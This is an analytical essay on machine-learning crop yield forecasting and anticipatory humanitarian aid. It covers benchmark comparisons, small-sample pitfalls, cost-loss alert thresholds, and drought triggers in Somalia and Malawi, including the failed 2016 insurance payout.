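To avoid leakage, the yield trend for a given year should be estimated only from earlier years. *From Rows to Yields* (Sabo, Meroni and colleagues, 2025), a study of summer crops in South Africa, fits the trend to the previous 12 years and gives it to the model as an input. It uses the median slope between pairs of years, so that a single drought has little effect on the trend. *Machine learning for regional crop yield forecasting in Europe* (Paudel, Boogaard and colleagues, 2022) uses the yields of the five previous years instead.

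Weather and satellite data cover forests and towns as well as fields, so the modeller uses a cropland map to pick out the fields and averages the data over them. The modeller then summarises the season by growth stage, since maize is most sensitive to weather while it flowers and fills its grain. Lee, Davenport and colleagues (2022), in *Operational maize yield forecasts for Sub-Saharan Africa*, did this for 150 districts in Kenya, Somalia, Malawi and Burkina Faso. To allow for sowing and germination, they start each district's season 20 days before greenness in the average satellite record reaches a quarter of its seasonal rise. They count the next 60 days as leafy growth and the rest as flowering and grain filling. A wrong assumption of this kind, about the type of maize that farmers had planted, delayed Malawi's drought insurance payout in 2016.

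Lee and colleagues calculate 33 quantities for every ten-day period. Eight are standard, such as total rainfall and average temperature, and the others include the number of dry days and of unusually hot days. A monthly rainfall total is the same whether 100 millimetres falls in steady showers or in two storms three weeks apart. Compared with standard monthly inputs, the finer inputs cut the average percentage error by about 10 points.

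The modeller then fits a model and refits it each year once the latest harvest is known, as in the rolling tests of hunger forecasts. The modeller also trains a separate version for each forecast date in the season. February's version uses only data that would have been available by February in past years, including the unreliable first vegetation estimates.

### Twenty seasons in 560 rows

Malawi has 28 districts, so 20 seasons of yields give 560 rows. But a drought usually hits much of the country at once, and 28 dry districts in one year are closer to one observation of a drought than to 28. If $N$ rows fall into years of $m$ districts each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between districts' anomalies in the same year, the rows carry about as much information on the average effect of a season as

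$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 560 rows are worth 39. With $\rho = 0.8$, they are worth 25, and if all districts rise and fall together, they are worth 20, the number of seasons. Adding districts barely helps. The South African study had 184 maize records, but these came from eight provinces over 23 seasons.

Random splits hide this problem because the training data can include the same season's yields from districts next to those being tested. The same kind of leak occurs with hunger classifications. *CY-Bench* (Kallenberg, Paudel and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of maize and wheat yields with matching weather and satellite data, therefore holds out one whole year at a time. This lets the model train on years after the test year. A rolling test prevents that, but with 20 seasons of data it leaves few years to score.

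Having so few seasons also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. With 20 independent seasons, two unrelated series will have a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 one time in 20. Measuring 33 quantities every ten days over a 120-day season gives 396 possible inputs, and about 20 of them would pass that threshold by chance. A modeller who treated the 560 rows as independent would lower the threshold to 0.08 and, if the districts varied together, accept most of the useless inputs. Lee and colleagues evaluate their models on data left out of training because small yield samples often produce models that fit noise.

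Larger models therefore add little accuracy. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 machine-learning models on the CY-Bench data. Neural networks that used raw daily weather data did not consistently beat simpler models that used monthly summaries. For South Africa, searching for the best conventional model took 14 days on a computing cluster. TabPFN, the pre-trained network that also did well on hunger classifications, took six minutes on four processors, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Most ministries would find TabPFN much easier to rerun each year.

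### The simple forecasts a model has to beat

Three simple alternatives to a yield forecasting model are always available: the district's average yield, its trend extended by a year, and a regression on one satellite reading, the season's peak greenness. Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues compared the models in their benchmark with the average, the trend, and LPJmL, a simulation of crop growth driven by daily weather. The benchmark covers maize in 36 countries and wheat in 27, with a rolling test over each country's last five years. The table gives medians across countries. Errors are percentages of the average yield, and correlations can range from −1 to 1.

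| Crop | Forecast | Typical error | Correlation across districts in one year | Correlation across years in one district | Correlation of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | Trend | 25.4% | 0.71 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Maize | TabICL, a pre-trained network | 24.2% | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Maize | LPJmL | 34.1% | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Wheat | Trend | 18.3% | 0.73 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Wheat | TabDPT, a pre-trained network | 15.9% | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
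| Wheat | LPJmL | 23.5% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The models are good at predicting which districts have high yields, but an agriculture ministry already knows that. An early warning system needs to predict which years will be bad, and the models do this poorly. The maize forecasts have a correlation of 0.14 with yield anomalies, so they explain about 2% of the variation.

In the benchmark, machine learning beat the best traditional forecast in 26 of 36 countries for maize and 21 of 27 for wheat, with median error reductions of 8.8% and 11.9%. These figures are generous because, for each country, they compare the best of three traditional forecasts with whichever of 16 machine-learning models had the lowest test error, whereas a ministry has to choose its model before the season. Even with this advantage, machine learning did not beat the best traditional forecast for maize in ten countries.

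The trend's negative correlations also make the models' gains look larger than they are. After a bad harvest, a forecast based on past yields drops. If the next harvest is normal, the forecast has gone down while the yield has gone up, so a forecast made without weather data tends to score below zero. One neural network had almost no skill for maize, with a median anomaly correlation of 0.02, yet it counts as a significant improvement on the trend. With only five test years, the correlation between two unrelated series also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging over thousands of districts doesn't remove all of this noise because the districts share the same five seasons.

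In South Africa, the best conventional model had an error of 7.4% for maize. It significantly outperformed the average and the peak-greenness regression, but not the trend. It significantly outperformed all three baselines for soybeans but none for sunflowers.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In Europe, Paudel and colleagues forecast regional yields for 35 combinations of crop and country and beat a linear trend in 34 of them 60 days before harvest. Their median error was 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for the trend. But they fitted the trend to only five years. If yields have no real trend and vary by $\sigma$ around their mean, the expected squared error of a five-year trend line extended by one year is

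$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{(6-3)^2}{10}\right) = 2.1\,\sigma^2$$

while that of the plain five-year average is $1.2\,\sigma^2$. The trend line's typical error is then 32% larger. In regions without a trend, an average would have scored about 15.4% where the trend line scored 20.4%, and the models' lead could disappear. The study does not include that comparison. The CY-Bench trend is a fairer opponent because it uses up to ten years and falls back to the average where there is no significant trend.

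### Before planting: the El Niño forecasts

El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to bring drought to southern Africa, and climate models can often forecast it several months ahead. According to NASA Harvest's *Using El Niño forecasts to give early warning of crop failures*, researchers showed in 1994 that such forecasts matched maize yields in Zimbabwe, but nobody turned the finding into an operational system. In *Preseason maize and wheat yield forecasts for early warning of crop failure*, Anderson, Shukla and colleagues (2024) combined El Niño forecasts with estimates of its effects on crops from 60 years of yield records. Their forecasts had skill up to a year before harvest over considerable parts of the world's maize and wheat land, and maize in southeast Africa was among the most predictable.

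FEWS NET now uses this system. In June 2023, US forecasters put the chance that El Niño would last through the first three months of 2024 at over 90%, and the system produced a below-average maize outlook for southern Africa. According to NASA Harvest's *From El Niño to Early Action*, FAO began mobilising money in August for measures such as drought-tolerant, quick-maturing seed, ahead of the main planting season. By September, WFP had released $12.8 million for anticipatory action (aid delivered on a forecast, before the worst of a crisis). In late January and February 2024, a record dry spell of nearly 40 days killed crops in parts of Zimbabwe, Mozambique, Zambia and Malawi. The harvest was well below average in many countries, and about 20.9 million people were severely food insecure.

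The forecast was right about the region and came early enough to affect planting, but it could not show in June which districts would have the dry spell or how bad it would be. The money also came to only about 60 cents for each person who was later severely food insecure. NASA Harvest credits "forecasts such as these" with informing the agencies, but the agencies could also see the El Niño forecast itself, so it is unclear how much the yield model added. One correct forecast is also weak evidence of how often such forecasts are right. Hindcasts, which apply the method to past seasons, give users a better idea. FIS, a yield forecast tool from Wageningen in the Netherlands, publishes 30 years of hindcasts for forecasts issued up to two months before sowing.

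### From planting to flowering

Once the season starts, measured rain begins to replace climate forecasts. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings* (2026) trained a model on 25 national rice harvests in Sierra Leone. Its forecasts depended most on rain in May and June, when farmers plant, and satellite data on that rain are available by early July, months before harvest. But this result comes from a model refitted to all 25 years, so it shows how the model works, not whether it can forecast a new year. Yields also did not always follow rainfall. They collapsed in 2018 without a matching rainfall anomaly and reached record highs in 2020–2022 despite below-average rain, probably because government programmes gave farmers more inputs.

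Lee and colleagues found that forecast skill rises quickly during leafy growth and more slowly afterwards. Forecasts became good about 20 days after leafy growth ended, when the average percentage error fell below 20%. They reached this point in January in Malawi, May in Kenya and Somalia, and July in Burkina Faso.

In the CY-Bench data, the typical error of TabICL's maize forecasts was only about 0.4 points higher with data from half the season than with data from the whole season. Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues conclude that useful forecasts are already possible by mid-season. I think the difference is small because most of the accuracy comes from information available before sowing. The trend, which uses nothing from the current season, has an error only 1.2 points higher than TabICL's. The later data did help with the harder task of predicting how yields vary from year to year. They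 typically raised TabICL's correlation across years by 0.12, a large gain for a model that reaches only 0.33 with the whole season.

### Near harvest: models against official forecasters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has issued national yield forecasts since 1993 through its MARS system, in which analysts combine statistical models, crop simulations and other evidence. Paudel and colleagues added up their regional forecasts into national ones and compared them with the MARS forecasts.

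| Time of forecast | Cases in which machine learning had the lower error | Median error, machine learning | Median error, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days before harvest | 25 of 35 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 60 days before harvest | 22 of 35 | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| End of season | 13 of 35 | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The counts for 120 and 60 days use whichever of the study's two versions did better in each case. The newer version alone beat the analysts in 18 of 35 cases at 60 days, which is no better than chance. By the end of the season, the analysts were significantly better, probably because they also read farming magazines and news reports. A model that matches them two months before harvest could still save them work, especially in regions for which MARS issues no forecasts. Van der Velde and Nisini Scacchiafichi (2018) found no significant improvement in the MARS analysts' own forecasts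 for any crop at EU level between 2006 and 2015.

National forecasts can be accurate even when regional forecasts are poor. The model's national error for Spanish soft wheat was under 5%, but in four of the test years its forecasts for many regions were wrong by 25% or more. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For an aid agency, a surplus in one district makes up for a failed harvest in another only if traders or trucks move the grain.

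In early April 2024, about three quarters of the way through South Africa's growing season, Sabo and colleagues issued maize and soybean forecasts and compared them with those of the government's Crop Estimates Committee, which uses farmer surveys and field measurements. The forecasts differed from the committee's March figures by an average of 10% for maize and 22% for soybeans. The largest gap was in North West province, where TabPFN's forecasts were about 50% higher than the committee's for both crops. This was the only province where the committee expected a below-average yield, but the satellite greenness and weather inputs there looked close to normal. For maize, the committee's figures fell outside the model's 95% uncertainty range. If the committee was right, the model missed the one province where a warning was needed, and its uncertainty range for maize was far too narrow.

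### A drought worse than any in the record

A random forest forecasts by averaging past yields from similar conditions, so it can't forecast a yield lower than the lowest in its training data. If the worst past harvest was 1.0 tonne per hectare and a new drought cuts the yield to 0.5, the forecast will be at least 1.0, and usually higher because the average includes milder years. A linear model can forecast lower yields, but its forecasts may be unrealistic in an extreme drought, even falling below zero.

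Such droughts are not remote possibilities. If good and bad seasons come in random order, the chance that at least one of the next $k$ seasons will be worse than all $n$ in the record is

$$\frac{k}{n+k}$$

If the climate is stable, there is a 20% chance that a model trained on 20 seasons and used for five will be used in a season drier than any in its training data. A warming climate probably raises that figure in places that are getting drier.

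Models also perform poorly on extremes that resemble past ones. Paudel and colleagues sorted regional yields into five classes, from very low to very high. Their forecasts were in the right class for 71% of regions in an average potato year, but for only 52% when maize failed in central Europe in 2015 and 53% when wheat failed in northern France in 2016. The forecasts generally stayed close to the trend or the average. Official forecasters also missed the French failure until shortly before harvest, according to *Transdisciplinary coordination is essential for advancing agricultural modeling with machine learning* (Sweet, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025).

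One remedy is to use a model's forecast only when the season's inputs lie within the range of its training data, as Sweet and colleagues recommend, and otherwise to pass the case to an analyst. Crop simulations also provide evidence because they contain rules for how plants respond to heat and water shortage. In the benchmark, the LPJmL simulation had the highest correlation with wheat yields from year to year, though its overall errors were large. But Sweet and colleagues note that simulations also underestimate the damage from extreme heat and drought, so both kinds of forecast are likely to be too optimistic in the worst years.

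### Borrowing harvests from other countries

Training a crop yield model takes at least 10 years of harvest data, and preferably 20 or 30, according to Frank Davenport of the Climate Hazards Center, which builds FEWS NET's yield models (quoted in Button, 2024, *Machine learning "opens up new avenues" for crop yield forecasting*). Instability has left Somalia with figures for some years but not others. FEWS NET has tried to fill such gaps by cleaning and publishing old statistics, including 4.7 million harvest results from 37 countries in 2024, and by training models in one country for use in another.

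Davenport, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Testing spatial out-of-sample area of influence for grain forecasting models*, tested the second approach with maize records from Burkina Faso, Kenya, Malawi and Somalia. Models trained on several countries made better forecasts for new places than models trained on one. This may be because a drought year in Kenya can be a wet one in Malawi, so adding a second country gives the model different weather to learn from as well as more records.

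Accuracy was highest where rainfall was medium to high and yields were good. This limits the method's value for early warning, since harvests fail most often in dry, low-yielding areas. Davenport claims only that the models have high potential in the medium- and higher-producing areas of countries without data. A ministry in such a country has no local harvest records for testing a model trained elsewhere, so its best evidence is how well the model forecasts harvests in other dry countries left out of training.

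### GEOCIF in Malawi

GEOCIF, a machine-learning model developed by NASA Harvest, has gone further into regular use than most such models. It uses plant greenness measured by satellite, rainfall, soil moisture, temperature, a measure of plant water loss, and past yields to calculate indicators of average conditions and of extremes such as heatwaves. According to EO Handbook's *In Season Yield Forecasting for Decision Making in Malawi*, the model produces probabilistic forecasts two to three months before harvest and lists the climate factors that contribute most to the uncertainty.

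The Malawi work began in 2022 as a US-funded pilot with FAO. NASA Harvest reports that its staff adapted the model to forecast maize by district and sent monthly updates to the Ministry of Agriculture in the 2022/23 and 2023/24 seasons. In the second season, drought damaged nearly 1 million hectares of crops and cut yields by 23%, and the government declared an emergency in 23 of the 28 districts. The ministry used the forecasts to check its own crop survey. The National Committee on Crop Estimates then recommended making the model part of the survey.

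A committee's recommendation shows that officials found the forecasts useful, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Field teams collected independent data by harvesting and weighing maize from small plots in 523 fields across three districts in 2022 and in 261 fields in one district in 2023, both before the drought. NASA Harvest's first comparison with field surveys found that the model "adequately captures the variation of yields across the country". Capturing this variation is the easier part of the task, as the CY-Bench results show, and a table of past averages would also capture much of it. Neither account reports how far the 2024 forecasts were from the final harvest. If officials adjusted the survey after seeing the forecasts, agreement between the two would be weaker evidence of accuracy.

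Outsiders can now make the comparison for later years. Sahajpal (2026), in *GEOCIF_v2*, provides dated forecast files, including one for Malawi's districts from 14 April 2026, and a file of historical results. Mid-April is the start of the harvest, so the Malawi file can't show how good the model was two months earlier. A test also needs official yields, which can arrive late. In June 2026, allAfrica reported that the ministry had not yet released its third round of crop estimates.

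### From harvest to hunger

Even a perfect yield forecast would not show how much grain a country will harvest, because farmers may plant less or abandon fields. Lee and colleagues, like most modellers, calculate yield as production divided by harvested area. Suppose farmers normally harvest 2 tonnes per hectare from 100,000 hectares. In a drought, they abandon 30,000 hectares and harvest 1.5 tonnes per hectare from the rest. Yield falls by 25%, but production falls by 47.5%, from 200,000 tonnes to 105,000. Anyone who applied the yield forecast to the usual area would underestimate the loss by almost half.

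Stocks and trade also matter. If $A$ is the harvested area and $Y$ the yield, the grain available in a country is roughly

$$A \times Y + \text{opening stocks} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}$$

Grain also moves within a country. In Malawi, surpluses from the north and centre usually help cover deficits in the south, where plots are small and soils are poor, so the south's food supply depends partly on harvests hundreds of kilometres away.

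Households also need money to buy grain, and a poor season cuts farm wages too, as it did in Ethiopia. Prices can stay high even when production improves. In June 2026, Malawi's maize sector was recovering from the previous year's difficulties, but high prices were still hurting families who had run out of their own grain before the harvest. A yield model would have shown only the better season. Forecasting hunger requires combining the yield forecast with the area planted, stocks, trade, prices and wages, either in a second model or in an analyst's scenario.

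## Setting the alert threshold and tying it to money

An aid agency that receives a forecast still has to decide whether to spend money in response. Suppose a model puts a district's chance of Crisis at 30%. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on what early aid costs and how much harm it prevents, so the threshold can't come from the model's test scores alone.

### The cost-loss rule

Let $C$ be the cost of early aid for one district, $L$ the loss that this aid avoids if the crisis comes, and $p$ the probability of the crisis. An agency that acts spends $C$ in every case and avoids $L$ with probability $p$. Compared with waiting, it gains $pL - C$ on average, so it should act when

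$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If early aid costs 1 million dollars and avoids a loss of 4 million, the alert threshold is a forecast probability of 25%. The table gives the agency's gain or loss compared with waiting.

| Decision | Crisis comes | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | Gains 3 million (avoids 4, spends 1) | Loses 1 million |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

At a probability of 25%, a one-in-four chance of gaining 3 million exactly balances a three-in-four chance of losing 1 million.

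Now suppose ten districts each have a 30% chance of Crisis, so the agency can expect three crises. If it acts in all ten, it spends 10 million dollars and avoids losses of 12 million, even though seven of its ten alarms are false. An agency that insisted on being right most of the time would miss this gain. The Kenyan study of child wasting proposed that 60% of a model's alarms should be right, but no single figure suits every decision. Sending a survey team costs little, which justifies a low threshold, while shipping grain costs more and needs a higher one.

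The two kinds of error also harm different people. Households suffer when a warning system misses a crisis. The *Somalia National Anticipatory Action Roadmap*, a plan published on ReliefWeb, attributes an estimated 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 to the drought of 2021–2023. A false alarm costs the donor money that would have bought aid for people elsewhere. Families who receive cash before a drought that never comes are usually better off. Repeated false alarms can also erode trust, as De Clercq (2026) points out in *Early warning meets optimization*, and people may then ignore a correct warning.

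An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore wait too long. Suppose 1.5 million of the 4 million dollars is relief the agency would otherwise pay for later, and the rest is animals, income and health that households would lose. Counting only the relief raises the threshold from 25% to 67%.

### Does a dollar spent early save seven?

The avoided loss is the hardest number in the rule to measure. WFP's *Saving lives, time and money* (2025), a brief issued jointly with FAO and OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, cites an FAO study across ten countries which found that each dollar spent on anticipatory action yields "up to" seven dollars in avoided losses and added benefits. Taken at face value, this much-quoted figure would put the threshold at one in seven, or 14%.

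The top of the range, seven, is close to the ratio of benefit to cost, 7.1, that FAO calculated for a project in Mongolia. *Mongolia Impact of Early Warning Early Action* (2018) describes the project. In late 2017, forecasts and snow maps pointed to a dzud, a winter in which deep, hard snow keeps animals from their pasture. FAO paid poor herding families for a goat and a sheep in December, before meat prices fell further, and gave them animal feed from February. In May 2018, FAO staff and local officials interviewed herders who had taken part and some who had not. The help cost $285 per household, and FAO valued the benefit at $2,008.

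More than half of that benefit, $1,110, came from feed preventing a fall in the market value of the herds. Another $778 was the value of animals that survived. The seven dollars of benefit per dollar spent went to the herders, not the donor. FAO evaluated its own project, chose the families for their vulnerability and did not pick the comparison group at random. It counted the cost of delivering the aid but not the cost of the years of monitoring behind the forecast. The benefit-cost ratio also comes from a case in which the forecast dzud occurred. If half of such alarms were false and the aid had no value in those years, the ratio would be about 3.5.

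Other estimates are lower. The WFP brief reports a return of 3.5 for animal feed in Kenya in 2017, and *An approach that works*, by Anticipation Hub, a platform for organisations that practise anticipatory action, gives a return of up to three dollars. Like the Mongolian figure, neither shows how much of the benefit the same money would have brought if it had arrived later.

de Brauw (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Anticipatory Action*, addresses that question for Lesotho, Madagascar and Mozambique, where WFP gave help before the El Niño drought of 2023–24. The comparison is between a transfer before the drought and one of the same size after it starts. In Lesotho, 41,200 people received early help. Their food consumption scores were 3.2 points higher than those of a control group, and de Brauw values each point at $2 per person, which comes to about $264,000. Recipients were also 17.5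 percentage points less likely to sell extra livestock because of the drought. From the income that those animals would have earned over five years, de Brauw calculates a further $635,000.

The WFP brief reports that in southern Africa, one dollar spent before the drought had the same effect as $1.30 spent later, and calls the estimate conservative. De Brauw leaves out gains in dignity and in some ways of coping, and assumes that the later aid would arrive in time. But the method gives too little weight to false alarms. It treats the cost of helping the wrong people in Lesotho as negligible because the programme reached only 5.9% of those in need. A small programme can still help the wrong people, and a study of one drought that occurred can't account for years when a drought is forecast but doesn't happen.

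WFP (2025) reviewed 16 studies from 12 countries in a synthesis of the agency's own evidence. Eight of the ten that reported the share of households with acceptable food consumption found that early aid raised it, but only one of these results was statistically significant. Nine of twelve found that households relied less on measures such as skipping meals, and three found the opposite. Only two of the studies, in Nepal and Bangladesh, were randomised trials, and both concerned floods. Their control groups also received cash, but later, so the trials are a fair test of timing. According to the WFP brief, people who got the money before the flood went hungry less and skipped fewer meals. None of the eight drought studies was randomised, so the evidence is weakest for drought, the hazard that food-security forecasts most often cover.

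The choice of estimate changes the threshold enormously. Suppose an agency that waits keeps its dollar, and spends it on late aid if the drought comes or on another emergency if it doesn't. The dollar is then worth 1 in both cases. Spent early, it is worth 1.3 if the drought comes and some smaller amount $w$ if it doesn't. Acting early is better when

$$1.3\,p + w\,(1-p) > 1$$

If money spent on a false alarm is worth nothing, the agency should act only when the forecast probability is above 77%. If cash given to poor families in a normal year is worth half what it costs ($w = 0.5$), the threshold is about 63%.

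| Estimate | Value of a dollar spent early, if the hazard comes | Alternative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia, FAO | 7.1 | No early aid | 14% |
| Kenya, cited by WFP | 3.5 | No early aid | 29% |
| Southern Africa, de Brauw | 1.3 | Same money later | 63–77% |

The low thresholds suit places where late aid probably won't arrive, and the high ones suit places where it reliably will. An agency setting a trigger therefore has to estimate what donors would do without it. All three ratios also leave out most of what Bharadwaj, King and Budimir call build funding, the money for setting up data, forecasts and plans, which they distinguish from the "fuel" that pays for the aid. Anticipation Hub's *Beyond 'Does it work?'* lists the return after these costs among the questions donors and governments are now asking.

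### When the stated probability is wrong

The rule works only if the forecast is calibrated. An overconfident forecast states probabilities that are too extreme. Suppose that the true frequency lies only half as far from a region's average crisis rate as the forecast does. If $b$ is the average rate and $s$ the stated probability, then

$$\text{observed frequency} = b + 0.5\,(s-b)$$

With the same costs as before, an agency that trusts the stated figures makes opposite mistakes in two regions.

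| Region's average crisis rate | Stated probability | Observed frequency | What the agency does | Cost of the mistake per district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 22.5% | Acts, but should wait | 0.1 million dollars |
| 40% | 20% | 30% | Waits, but should act | 0.2 million dollars |

The agency can correct this without changing the model. It groups past forecasts by stated probability, counts how often Crisis followed, and finds the stated probability at which the observed frequency reaches 25%. In this example, that probability is 35% in the calmer region and 10% in the hungrier one, so no single national cut-off would suit both.

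This check needs many forecasts from a test that mimics real use. With 50 independent forecasts near the threshold, an observed frequency of 25% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true figure could easily be 15% or 35%. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring districts share droughts. The IPC also undercounts crises. If working groups miss 15% of them, as in the earlier example, the agency should act at an observed frequency of 21% rather than 25%.

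### When the money covers only five districts

The cost-loss rule assumes that the agency can pay for every district above the threshold, but budgets are rarely large enough. In the hypothetical example below, aid costs 1 million dollars per district, and the agency has 5 million. All eight districts pass the test because the expected avoided loss is above 1 million in each, but the agency can fund only five.

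| District | Probability of Crisis | Avoidable loss (millions) | Expected avoided loss (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 | 1.4 |
| B | 60% | 4 | 2.4 |
| C | 55% | 4 | 2.2 |
| D | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| E | 45% | 6 | 2.7 |
| F | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |
| G | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| H | 28% | 4 | 1.1 |

Funding the five districts most likely to be in Crisis (A to E) avoids an expected 10.2 million dollars of losses. Funding the five with the highest expected avoided loss (B, C, E, F and G) avoids an expected 11.7 million. The second method gives nothing to district A, which is the most likely to be in Crisis, perhaps because few people live there or because its roads are so bad that early aid achieves little. The district's governor would find that hard to accept, so the agency should agree on the ranking method before anyone knows the forecasts.

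The budget also raises the threshold. A district with an avoidable loss of 4 million dollars now needs a probability above 50% to displace district F, up from 25% when money was plentiful. If all districts have the same avoidable loss, only the order of the probabilities matters, so an overconfident forecast that ranks the districts correctly leads to the same five as a calibrated one. Calibration matters again when the agency has to decide whether to spend the money this season or save it for the next.

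In an Oxford thesis on rice-growing areas of India, De Clercq treats this kind of choice as an optimisation problem, allocating several types of aid in phases under a fixed budget. Most schemes give everyone in an area the same amount, although farmers without irrigation may need more than those with it. De Clercq compares the optimised allocation with a uniform one in a simulation, and the data on farmers' vulnerability are also simulated, so the method still needs a trial with real households.

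### Triggers in use

A trigger is a threshold that an agency and its donors agree on in advance, together with the money and actions that follow. Most food-security triggers apply to projections that analysts already publish.

OCHA's plan for Somalia released money when projections showed more than 20% of the population in Phase 3 or worse, and either a further 5% increase in that group or more than 2.5% of the population in Phase 4 or worse. The figures came very close to these thresholds in 2019. In June 2020, projections for July to September put 22% of the population in Phase 3 or worse, and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund allocated $15 million. Seyffer and colleagues attribute the projections to the combined effects of COVID-19, desert locusts and floods, not drought, and a trigger that relied on low rainfall would have missed them.

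OCHA's trigger for Ethiopia combines FEWS NET and IPC projections with seasonal rainfall forecasts, and fires only if drought is among the causes of the projected hunger. The Red Cross trigger for Zimbabwe has two stages. The first is an El Niño forecast, and the second, which releases the food-security actions, is a FEWS NET projection of Phase 4.

The Red Cross drought plan for Somalia, approved in 2024, requires two conditions to be met at once. One is based on a forecast of the SPI-12, an index that compares twelve months of rain with the usual amount for that place, and the other on an index that weights FEWS NET's projected phases by population. According to the plan's summary on ReliefWeb, the rainfall index captures the hazard and the projection captures people's vulnerability to it.

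Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms but misses more crises. Suppose each indicator catches 80% of crises and gives a false alarm in 20% of calm seasons. If their errors are independent, the combination catches 64% of crises and gives false alarms in 4% of calm seasons. The real effect is probably smaller, because FEWS NET's analysts also use rainfall forecasts, so the two indicators may make the same mistakes. An agency with a low cost-loss threshold might prefer to act when either condition is met. Under the same assumptions, that would catch 96% of crises but give false alarms in 36% of calm seasons.

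Welthungerhilfe, a German aid organisation, sets out a third design in its *Anticipatory action plan drought Somaliland Somalia* (2026). The plan uses community reports, a drought index from Somaliland's disaster agency, and the IPC's three-month projection. Only the projection gives any lead time, because the other two indicators describe present conditions. The plan first took effect between June and October 2025 and reached 27,898 people.

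None of these triggers uses a probability, so an agency that wants to apply the cost-loss rule to a projection of Phase 4 has to find out how often such projections have come true.

### The same trigger with a different source

Seyffer and colleagues provide that history for both FEWS NET and the IPC in Somalia from 2017 to 2025. The two systems draw their areas differently and changed them over the years, so the researchers converted every map to a grid of cells about one kilometre wide. They then gave each district the phase that covered most of its area, and compared each projection with the same system's later assessment of current conditions.

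| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lead time of the projections | 4–8 months | 2–5 months |
| Rounds of projections compared | 24 | 12 |
| Projection matched the later assessment | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projection was too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projection was too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Average phase in assessments | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Average phase in projections | 2.43 | 2.30 |

FEWS NET was forecasting further ahead, so the IPC's slightly higher agreement is not evidence that it forecasts better. The researchers also had to match dates differently, comparing FEWS NET's projections with an assessment from the first month of the projected period and the IPC's with one from the month after that period ended.

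Both systems' projections were too severe more often than too mild, and the errors grew with the severity of the forecast. When either system projected Phase 4, the later assessment was more often a lower phase than Phase 4. When low projections were wrong, they tended to be too mild. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a wrong projection of Phase 1 can only be too mild and a wrong projection of Phase 5 can only be too severe. The largest errors came near or after the end of major droughts, when analysts expected the effects to last longer than they did. In 2018, FEWS NET's projections were too severe in more than 30 districts at once.

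Seyffer and colleagues doubt that aid explains much of the excess severity, because few agencies in Somalia were taking anticipatory action in those years. But ordinary food aid also responds to projections, so aid may explain more than they suggest.

The two systems differed most in how often they projected Phase 4 or 5. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected these phases for 20–30% of the projected months and the IPC for 0–10%. A Phase 4 trigger would therefore have fired much more often with FEWS NET's projections. The IPC data lack three assessment periods between June 2021 and July 2022, during a severe drought, which may account for some of the difference.

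A projection of Phase 4 that comes true less than half the time can still justify action if the cost-loss threshold is 25%. Changing the data source while keeping the same cut-off is risky. The Red Cross faced this problem in January 2025, when its Somali trigger was met just as FEWS NET went offline after a freeze on US aid. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*, written by members of the research team and the Red Cross, warns that simply substituting IPC data could lead to fewer activations and later aid, and advises testing and resetting the trigger first. One way to reset it is to compare both sources over the same past years and choose the IPC cut-off above which crises followed as often as they did above the old cut-off.

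*QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia*, a trigger procedure published by HeiGIT, the Heidelberg institute that works with the Red Cross, now uses IPC data. In April 2025, the Red Cross's emergency fund allocated 984,393 Swiss francs to help 34,800 people in northern and central Somalia, according to IFRC's *Somalia_Drought* (2025). The fund classed the operation as drought response, not anticipatory action.

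### Malawi's drought insurance in 2016

A trigger can also fail because of an assumption that nobody has checked for years. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, set up a company that sells drought insurance to governments. Malawi paid a $4.7 million premium for the 2015–16 season. The policy would cover part of the cost of aid, up to $30 million, if the company's model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people.

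That model, Africa RiskView, is a crop-water model and contains no machine learning. It uses satellite rainfall to estimate whether a reference crop got the water it needed over its growing period. It uses any shortfall and fixed data on people's vulnerability to calculate the number affected, and then the cost of helping them.

A severe El Niño drought led the president to declare an emergency in April 2016. In May, the government and its partners estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated 20,594, and no payout was due, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid. The model placed all of these people in two central districts, although field surveys found the worst damage in the south.

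African Risk Capacity (2016) investigated because the government's estimate was much higher than the model's. It first checked the software, which had worked as designed, and the satellite rainfall data, which agreed with Malawi's rain gauges. It then surveyed households with researchers from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources. The model assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to varieties that take 90 days, which made up about 60% of the maize planted, according to Reeves. A shorter season leaves less time for late rain to make up for a dry spell, and that year's rain was particularly bad for the faster maize.

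When the model used the right type of maize, its estimate of the number of people affected rose from 20,594 to about 2 million, and the insurer agreed to pay $8.1 million. It announced the payout in November 2016, and the money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned on receiving any payout in May 2016, so that it could start distributing food by August. The full response was expected to cost $395 million, so the payout covered about 2% of it.

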